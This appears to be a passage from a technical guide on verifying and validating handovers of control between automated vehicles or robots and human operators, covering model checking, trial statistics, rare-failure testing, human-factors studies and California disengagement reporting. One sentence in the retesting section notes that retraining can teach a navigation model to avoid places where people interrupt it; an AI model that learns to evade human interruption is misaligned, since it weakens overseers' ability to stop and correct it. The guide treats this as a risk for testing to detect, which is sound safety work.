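Engineers at the California Institute of Technology used the model checker Spin on Alice, a driverless car they built for a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA could send Alice three emergency commands: pause, run and disable. The engineers wrote seven properties that the software handling these commands had to satisfy. One was that a disabled car must eventually stay disabled with its brake fully on.

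Spin showed that an early version of the software did not change state as required when an emergency command arrived. The software read the latest command only at the start of each processing cycle. If DARPA sent "pause" during a cycle and "run" immediately afterwards, the software never processed the pause and Alice kept driving. The engineers changed the program to queue the commands and process every one. A tester who pressed "pause" and waited for the car to stop would probably never have found this fault.

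Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor*, checked the program that selects which planner controls an experimental electric vehicle as it drives between two car parks. If the GPS or the route planning fails, this supervisor switches to a planner that tries to stop the vehicle beside the road. If that planner also fails, the supervisor triggers emergency braking. They used the model checker Spin to prove seven requirements in 247 seconds. The hardest requirement was that the vehicle can always reach its goal or ends in one of two stopped states. Spin explored 127 million transitions to check it.

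The researchers also had Spin check a requirement that should fail, namely that the vehicle never reaches its goal. Spin disproved it in 0.6 seconds. This check is useful because a vehicle that can't move would satisfy many safety requirements. The researchers then simulated a GPS failure, first in a simulator and then on the real vehicle, and the vehicle stopped beside the road both times.

Krook and colleagues' proof assumes that the other components work as described. They acknowledge that it doesn't cover hazard detection or brake or steering failures. Emergency braking also satisfies the requirements, although it is likely to leave the vehicle in a live lane. After a sensor failure, the vehicle only has to stop "eventually", so a stop an hour later would meet the requirement.

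One of the published formulas also seems to lack a pair of brackets. In words, the requirement is that a safe stop happens only after an error and only if the safe-stop planner succeeded. As printed, a sensor failure alone satisfies the formula. Spin may have checked a correct version, but a proof doesn't show whether the formula matches the intended requirement. *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol*, on automated air traffic control, argues for this reason that debugging specifications deserves more attention.

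Rodrigues (2024), in *Formal Analysis of an Authority Transfer Protocol for UAVs*, applied model checking to a protocol that passes control of a drone from one ground station to another. He built three versions of the model, using what he learned from each to build the next. Such iteration is typical of this work, and much of the work's value comes from having to specify exactly what should happen when the link drops.

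### How many successes are enough

Radios, brakes and computers also need physical trials. Suppose each transfer succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then n transfers in a row succeed with probability pⁿ. If the robot passes n trials without a failure, the tester can reject any value of p that would have made this very unlikely. At 95 per cent confidence, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 0.05, so to support a reliability of p she needs

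n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p.

| Reliability | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If the true reliability were 95 per cent, a run of 59 successes would happen less than one time in 20. Showing a reliability of at least p with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/(1 − p) trials without a failure.

The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance. If she starts again after every failure until she gets 59 successes in a row, any robot will eventually pass. A robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would need about 5,000 trials on average, which a simulator can run overnight. If engineers repair a fault after a failure, she can fairly restart the count, but only from zero.

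The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the tester runs 59 of them over ten afternoons, and each afternoon's weather determines whether the radio works. She then has only ten independent results, which support a reliability of 74 per cent. Running the same simulation 59 times with identical inputs gives her only one independent result.

Unrepresentative trials are just as misleading. Suppose transfers succeed 99.9 per cent of the time on a good link but 70 per cent of the time on a weak one, and a tenth of real transfers happen on a weak link. Overall reliability is then about 97 per cent. A tester who works only on a good link has a 74 per cent chance of getting 299 successes in a row, and would then claim 99 per cent reliability. For the same reason, 180 passes in the matrix can't be counted as 180 trials of reliability, because four-fifths of those cases contain a fault and the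 tester chose them for variety rather than frequency.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) adds that the test must judge success correctly. A test program that counts a transfer as successful when the screen turns green will miss every case in which the screen turns green but the robot ignores the operator.

Testing alone can't establish very high reliability. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50 per cent. Verifying a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the target for catastrophic failures in airliners, would therefore take about 115,000 years of testing. Evidence from the design reduces the testing needed. If engineers are already 95 per cent confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n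 likely. Model checking can add to that prior confidence if the model matches the system.

### Searching for rare failures

Suppose a transfer fails only when the link drops and the acceptance is also late. If the link drops once in 1,000 transfers and the acceptance is independently late once in 100, the failure rate is one in 100,000. A simulator that draws both events at their natural rates needs about 33 million runs to estimate this rate with a relative standard error of 5.5 per cent.

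Importance sampling makes the rare events common and then corrects for having done so. If x is a run, p(x) its natural probability and q(x) its probability in the altered simulator, the estimate from N runs is

(1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the tester raises both events to a probability of one half, about a quarter of the runs fail. Each failure gets a weight of (0.001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.00004, and a quarter of that is 0.00001, the right answer. A thousand runs now give the same precision as 33 million did.

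The method works well only if the tester makes every important route to failure common enough in her runs. Suppose transfers also fail when the battery is nearly flat, which happens once in 5,000 runs, and she leaves that event at its natural rate. Her thousand runs have an 82 per cent chance of missing it entirely. She would then report a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 when the true rate is 21 in 100,000, and she could not detect the mistake from her results. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that some existing methods can dangerously underestimate rare failures in this way, and proposes calculating an upper bound on the failure rate instead.

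Adaptive stress testing looks for routes the tester hasn't thought of. A search algorithm, often a reinforcement learning program, controls the disturbances in a simulator. It scores highly when the system fails, and higher still when the disturbances that caused the failure were likely. On the robot, it might find that a dropout of 2.1 seconds just after an acceptance is enough to cause a failure, whereas a random search would mostly find failures that need a storm and a flat battery together. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure rate as separate tasks. A tester can run the search first, then use the failures it finds to decide which events to make more common in the importance sampling.

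### Retesting after the machine has learned

Test results apply to the version that produced them. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that predictions from past operation assume the future will resemble the past, so an assurance argument has to deal with software updates and with effects that build up over time. How much to retest depends on what changed:

| Change | Test again | Evidence that can stand |
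|---|---|---|
| Retrained navigation model | When it asks for help, how early it asks, whether it obeys stop commands, and how fast transfers are with the new model running | The protocol proof and the tests of the separate brake circuit |
| New transfer software | The formal model, the proof and the whole matrix | Tests of the brake circuit, if the software can't affect it |
| New radio or processor | Timing, lost links and delayed messages | The protocol proof, if its assumptions about messages still hold |

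The protocol proof remains valid after the navigation software is retrained only if the engineer's formal model allows for changes in the software's behavior. She can allow for them by letting the software send any message at any moment in the model. The proof then also holds for every later version that uses the same messages. If she instead assumes that the software sends only appropriate messages, she has to revisit the proof after each update. Krook, Kianfar and Fabian note in *Formal Synthesis of Safe Stop Tactical Planners for an Automated Vehicle* that updating a formal model by hand can introduce errors, while automating the update may be difficult.

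Retraining the navigation model resets the count of successes to zero for any reliability figure that involves the model. Retraining can shift the confidence scores that trigger a takeover request, and it can teach the model to avoid places where people interrupt it. Testing only the stop button would not reveal either change.

A model that keeps learning in use is harder to verify, and ISO/IEC's controllability requirements have a separate heading for continuous learning systems. If 299 trials are spread over a month of learning, each trial tests a slightly different robot. Rueß and Burton (2022) observe in *Safe AI* that current certification requires complete and correct specifications before operation begins, an assumption that no longer holds for AI systems.

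A practical compromise is to let a copy of the model learn while the robots use a frozen version. Engineers test the copy and release it only if it passes. But frequent releases weaken the statistical evidence. If a company tests a new version every week, requiring 299 trials without a failure, and every version has a true reliability of exactly 99 per cent, the chance that at least one passes during the year is about 93 per cent. To reduce that chance to about 5 per cent, the company must require 688 trials without a failure each week. It also needs fresh scenarios each time, because if engineers add failed tests to the training data, the model may learn those tests without getting better at anything else.

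## Validating transfer with people and in service

A robot can pass all 180 cases in its test matrix even if half of its operators overlook the takeover request on their screens. Validation is meant to find such problems, first in studies and then in daily service. Clause 9 of ISO/IEC TS 8200 has separate headings for the validation process, its output and "retrospective validation", and an annex gives an example of the documentation. Most published validation methods come from research on cars.

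### Designing a study

A study needs a claim that its results could disprove. For the grocery robot, the claim might be that at least 95 per cent of trained operators can take over steering and speed control from a robot that has stopped beside a road, drive it to a safe place and return control, without a wheel entering the road.

Participants should resemble the people who will do the job. In its code of practice for automated driving, EUCAR (2022), the research association of Europe's vehicle makers, tells researchers to consider age, gender, social and cultural background, and previous experience with automation or computers. The robot's own engineers are poor participants because they know where it fails. Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues (2021), in *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval*, point out that testing only less skilled drivers could give different results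 from testing average ones, although it is hard to determine who counts as less skilled. Researchers can recruit extra participants who are likely to struggle, then report those participants' results separately.

According to Westerhuis and colleagues, a new user's understanding of an automated system is unstable, and confident users tend to forget the system's limits. The company should therefore test operators in their first week and again after a few months.

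Participants should get the same training as real users. Many car buyers get little more than a manual, so a study in which a researcher spends half an hour explaining the takeover signal doesn't show how those buyers would cope. A delivery company can include a two-day course in its study if all its operators take it.

The distraction should also be realistic. If operators normally help several robots, each participant should be busy with another robot when the request arrives. The researcher should score the work with that other robot, because a participant who neglects it to watch for the request isn't distracted. EUCAR advises car makers to measure how typical secondary tasks affect takeovers, and to forbid tasks that make takeovers unsafe.

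Westerhuis and colleagues list six types of transfer, which differ in who starts the transfer, who ends up in control and whether it is optional. A study that tests only takeover requests leaves out cases where the operator has to notice a fault herself or wants to give control back. The robot study should include both cases, along with a routine request and an urgent one.

The urgent request should come as a surprise, so each participant should face only one, at an unpredictable moment after a long quiet spell. People take over about a second faster the second time. This makes studies expensive, because observing 60 surprised operators requires 60 participants. The researcher can ask participants beforehand to consent to unexpected events in general, then explain the details afterwards.

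### Measuring more than reaction time

An operator who takes control in three seconds may still drive the robot into the road. Researchers can look for several kinds of problem:

| What to measure | How | A failure that reaction time would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of control | Compare speed, position and corrections with the same person's normal driving | She overcorrects and hits the kerb |
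| Errors | Count wrong commands and missed checks | She reverses without looking behind the robot |
| Understanding of who is in charge | Pause the trial, ask who controls steering and speed, and compare her answers with the system's record | She thinks the software still controls speed |
| Return of control | Record whether she waits for the software to engage | She turns to another robot too early |

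The measurements should cover at least the first minute after the transfer, because driving took up to 60 seconds to settle in research that Westerhuis and colleagues review.

EUCAR warns that confusion about who is in charge can lead directly to a hazard, for example when a driver thinks the automation is on but it is off. When a question testing for this confusion has two answers, people who don't know will guess correctly half the time, so a score of 80 per cent suggests that only 60 per cent know the answer. Westerhuis and colleagues caution that people's accounts of how a system works can be incomplete and unstable. Researchers should therefore watch what participants do as well as ask them.

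### Fixing the pass criteria

Before the first trial, the researcher should write down what counts as a success, which trials to exclude, how many people will take part and how many may fail. Otherwise, if an operator takes 11 seconds, she may be tempted to set the limit at 12 afterwards.

Choosing the limit is harder. Westerhuis and colleagues suggest the standard required for a driving licence as one possible threshold. They also cite drink-driving limits, where research led to agreed criteria, but no such agreement exists for transfers of control.

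Their statistical proposal is a non-inferiority test, which checks that a system is not unacceptably worse than a threshold. Let μ be the average safety score, τ the threshold and δ the largest acceptable shortfall. The researcher tries to reject the hypothesis

μ ≤ τ − δ.

If the true average is 0.2 standard deviations above the lowest acceptable average, τ − δ, the researcher needs 156 test results to have an 80 per cent chance of approving the system and at most a 5 per cent chance of approving an unacceptable one. If the gap is only 0.1 standard deviations, she needs 620. A stricter test, with a 95 per cent chance of approving the acceptable system and a 1 per cent chance of approving an unacceptable one, raises these numbers to 397 and 1,580. Westerhuis and colleagues suggest that a 5 per cent risk of approving an unsafe system may be too high.

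An average can also hide slow takeovers. If 95 drivers take over in 2 seconds with one design and 5 take 20 seconds, its average of 2.9 seconds looks better than that of a design with which every driver takes 3.2 seconds. For urgent takeovers, researchers should therefore score each person as a pass or a fail and count the passes.

### Twenty drivers out of twenty

The ISO 26262 controllability classes also depend on the share of people who can avoid harm:

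| Class | Description | Share of drivers or other people involved who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

A better class reduces the rigour the standard requires. For a frequent hazard that could kill someone, C3 leads to the highest safety level, D, while C2 leads to level C and C1 to level B. Car makers therefore have a financial reason to claim a better class.

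A common way to support such a claim is a rule usually credited to RESPONSE 3's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation* (2009), a European industry guide to driver-assistance systems. Under this rule, if 20 drivers out of 20 meet the pass criteria in valid trials, the test supports a controllability of 85 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If only 85 per cent of drivers could cope, the chance of 20 successes would be

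0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04.

The exact lower bound is the value of p for which p²⁰ = 0.05, which is about 86 per cent.

| True share of drivers who can cope | Chance that 20 out of 20 pass |
|---|---|
| 67% | 0.03% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Under an informative annex to ISO 26262, this result counts as evidence for class C2, even though C2 starts at 90 per cent. The zero-failure formula requires 29 successes to show 90 per cent and 299 to show 99 per cent.

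For a system with millions of users, 20 successes are weak evidence. If a million cars each make one urgent request a year, the result is compatible with up to 139,000 failed takeovers a year. Yet a design that 95 per cent of drivers can handle would fail the test almost two times out of three.

The result also depends on which trials count as valid. Suppose 25 people take part and five never respond. If the researcher excludes those five as invalid, she can report 20 successes out of 20. If she counts them as failures, the lower bound on the success rate drops from 86 to about 62 per cent.

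The best defence of the rule is that 20 drivers are enough to expose a bad design. If a third of drivers can't cope, the chance that 20 out of 20 pass is about 1 in 3,300. Makers can also choose a scenario harder than most real ones and combine the result with other evidence. EUCAR's newer code recommends expert assessments during design and allows sign-off based on customer tests, expert assessments or both. It also calls for further evaluation after the car goes on sale.

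That defence works best for rare faults. If an assistance system malfunctions once in a million hours and 13.9 per cent of drivers can't cope, an uncontrolled malfunction happens about once in 7.2 million hours. But an automated car may issue a takeover request once every ten hours in normal use. At the same failure rate, a takeover would fail about once every 72 hours. The RESPONSE 3 code was written for assistance systems, so a maker who applies its rule to routine takeover requests also needs a strong fallback.

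### Simulators and real roads

Simulators let researchers test situations that would be too dangerous on a road, but participants may suspect that the automated car will fail. Westerhuis and colleagues describe a 2014 simulator experiment in which drivers who expected the automation to fail took over before it reached its limits. Owners who trust their cars may not take over that early.

Participants also know that a crash can't hurt them, which could make them slower to react or more willing to swerve. The samples are often narrow too. Gold and colleagues' drivers all worked for BMW, and George and colleagues recruited theirs from one university's community.

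These problems don't always make people look quicker than they are. In Eriksson, Banks and Stanton's comparison, the motorway drivers took control about a third faster than the simulator drivers, although differences in training and controls may explain the gap. A cleaner test would have the same people use the same controls in both settings, with half starting on the road and half in the simulator.

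Designers often do not need to convert simulator results exactly into road values. A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same values as the road, and relative validity if it ranks conditions in the same order. Relative validity is enough to choose the better of two warning sounds, but a designer setting a time budget in seconds needs absolute validity or measurements from real vehicles.

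*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic* describes a compromise in which researchers imitate an assistance system on real roads early in its development. One general way is to have a hidden driver play the part of the automation. Participants face real traffic, but they are safer than an ordinary owner would be because the hidden driver can step in. Researchers still can't ethically stage a surprise emergency among other road users, so the first evidence about urgent takeovers in real traffic often comes from the product in service.

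### Logs, drills and withdrawal

Retrospective validation uses evidence from a system already in use to check whether it serves its purpose. For each transfer, the delivery company can log when the robot sent the request, when the request appeared on the screen, when the operator engaged, when she gave her first useful command and how the transfer ended. EUCAR recommends that cars record whether the driver or the automation was in control before, during and after an incident.

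The log must include requests that nobody answered. If operators answer 98 of 100 requests within ten seconds and never answer the other two, the average response time for the 98 looks good, but the system has missed its target of 99 per cent within ten seconds. The company should also compare the log with its study. If the median response time was six seconds in the study but is 11 seconds in service, operators may have more robots to look after than the participants had.

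A log of requests doesn't include those the robot should have sent but didn't, as when it mistakes a canal for a wet road. To find such cases, the company has to look at accidents, complaints and a random sample of journeys that seemed uneventful.

Unannounced drills let operators practise handling rare urgent requests and give the company data. For example, the system could show an operator a recorded scene that looks like a live request, while the real robot sits in its depot. The system must end the drill immediately if a real robot needs her. With 30 operators and a drill every fortnight, the company gets 780 results a year, although these come from only 30 people and may not apply to new staff.

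Drills have drawbacks too. If they always come on Monday mornings, operators will expect them, and if nine urgent requests in ten are drills, operators may take all requests less seriously. A car maker can't stage emergencies for its customers, but a company testing a software agent can insert a dangerous command among ordinary permission requests, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, as long as the software blocks the command whatever the person decides.

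The company also needs to decide in advance which results will make it withdraw the robots. Suppose its target is at most one late answer per 100 requests, and it investigates whenever it finds 18 or more in a batch of 1,000. If the true rate is exactly 1 per cent, about 1.4 per cent of batches will trigger an investigation by chance. If the rate doubles, about 70 per cent of batches will trigger one. A single serious failure, such as a robot entering a road after a failed transfer, is reason enough to withdraw that version until engineers find the cause.

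Regulators may also restrict testing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules in 2026 that let it shrink a company's test fleet, limit where or when the fleet operates, or require a test driver in the car. It can impose these restrictions immediately if there is an imminent hazard. After a suspension, the company can't resume testing until it has described how it fixed the problem. The rules don't set the number of failed takeovers that would justify a restriction, so companies still need their own thresholds.

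### What disengagement reports count

People can easily misread a count of transfers, as California's experience shows. Since 2014, the state has required companies that test automated cars to report disengagements, meaning cases where a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or other concern. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the latest reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. The DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

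Disengagement counts can differ widely depending on how the reporting rule is read. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered a switch to manual driving after a detected failure, or when safe operation required it. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* later described the same rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones. Suppose test drivers switch off the automation 20 times after a failure, 30 times for safety and 50 times because they have reached the depot. The first description gives 50 disengagements and the second gives 100.

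Routes can distort the comparison even when companies count in the same way. In this invented example, each company drives 100,000 miles:

| | City miles | City disengagements | Motorway miles | Motorway disengagements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 1 | 91 |
| Company B | 20,000 | 25 | 80,000 | 10 | 35 |

Company A has fewer disengagements per mile both in the city and on motorways, but 2.6 times as many overall, because it does most of its testing in the city.

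The reports also left out cars operating under deployment permits, which allow commercial service. A company that moved its most reliable cars into service would therefore report a worse rate for its remaining test cars. A low count can also be a bad sign, because test drivers may wait too long to step in if their company rewards them for avoiding disengagements.

California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under these rules, companies must report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure that affected the driving task. They must report such a takeover even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened. Reports are monthly, and the requirement starts 120 days after the rules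 take effect, which would be 26 August if they took effect on the day of approval.

The DMV says that disengagement reports gave no meaningful safety insights and that the new measure focuses on safety-critical failures. This is an improvement, but companies still decide what counts as a failure. If a car drives too close to a cyclist while all its components work normally, one company may report the driver's takeover and another may not. The reports give each failure's time, place and cause, but don't have to include how long the driver took to respond or how well she drove afterwards.

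Routes also still matter. Companies have to report miles for each vehicle and permit, but not for each type of road, so outsiders can't separate city driving from motorway driving as in the example above. The new reports of hard braking cover only roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, so a company that tests only on slower streets will have none to report.

The rules for driverless cars address problems like those in the San Francisco power cut. Companies must report how long each test car was immobilised before a person drove it, how they removed it, and whether it blocked emergency services or stopped near other immobilised cars from the same fleet. They must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

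### A validation record

The delivery company might submit the following record to an assessor. All the details are invented.

| Item | Company's entry | Assessor's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At least 95% of trained operators can take over a robot stopped beside a road, move it to safety and return control | Clear and testable |
| Version | Transfer software 4.2, navigation model 17, current operator screen | Same as the planned release |
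| Participants | 60 new operators from three depots, none involved in development | Suitable, but leaves out experienced operators |
| Training | Standard two-day course | Acceptable, since all operators take it |
| Setting | Real robots on a closed street, in daylight | No evidence for the planned night deliveries |
| Distraction | Helping a second robot, with a score for that work | Realistic |
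| Urgent event | One per person, after 40 to 70 quiet minutes | Preserves the surprise |
| Pass criteria, fixed before the first trial | Engage within 10 seconds, keep the robot off the road, and wait for confirmation when returning control | Suitable |
| Exclusions | Equipment faults only | No trial qualified |
| Response time | Median 4 seconds, slowest 9 seconds | Within the limit |
| Result | 58 passes and 2 failures | 97% passed, but the 95% lower bound is about 90% |
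| Cause of failures | Both operators turned to another robot before the software confirmed the return | Probably a fault in the screen design |
| Fallback | The robot stopped within two seconds both times | Encouraging, but only two cases |
| Monitoring in service | Log of every request, monthly drills, withdrawal if a robot enters a road after a failed transfer | Acceptable |

The assessor should reject this record. Although 97 per cent of participants passed, the result doesn't support the claim of a 95 per cent pass rate with the usual confidence. One of the two operators who failed was on her phone, but the company can't exclude her because its exclusion rule covers only equipment faults. Even without her, 58 passes out of 59 would support a claim of only about 92 per cent.

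The missing night trials are a separate reason for rejection. EUCAR's release criteria, which draw on an ISO document about the safety of a system's intended functions, require the validation strategy to cover every specified use, even for conditional acceptance. The company could limit its application to daytime deliveries, but it would still have to fix the screen and repeat the study with new participants. It could plan for 59 people, all of whom must pass, or for 93, of whom one may fail.
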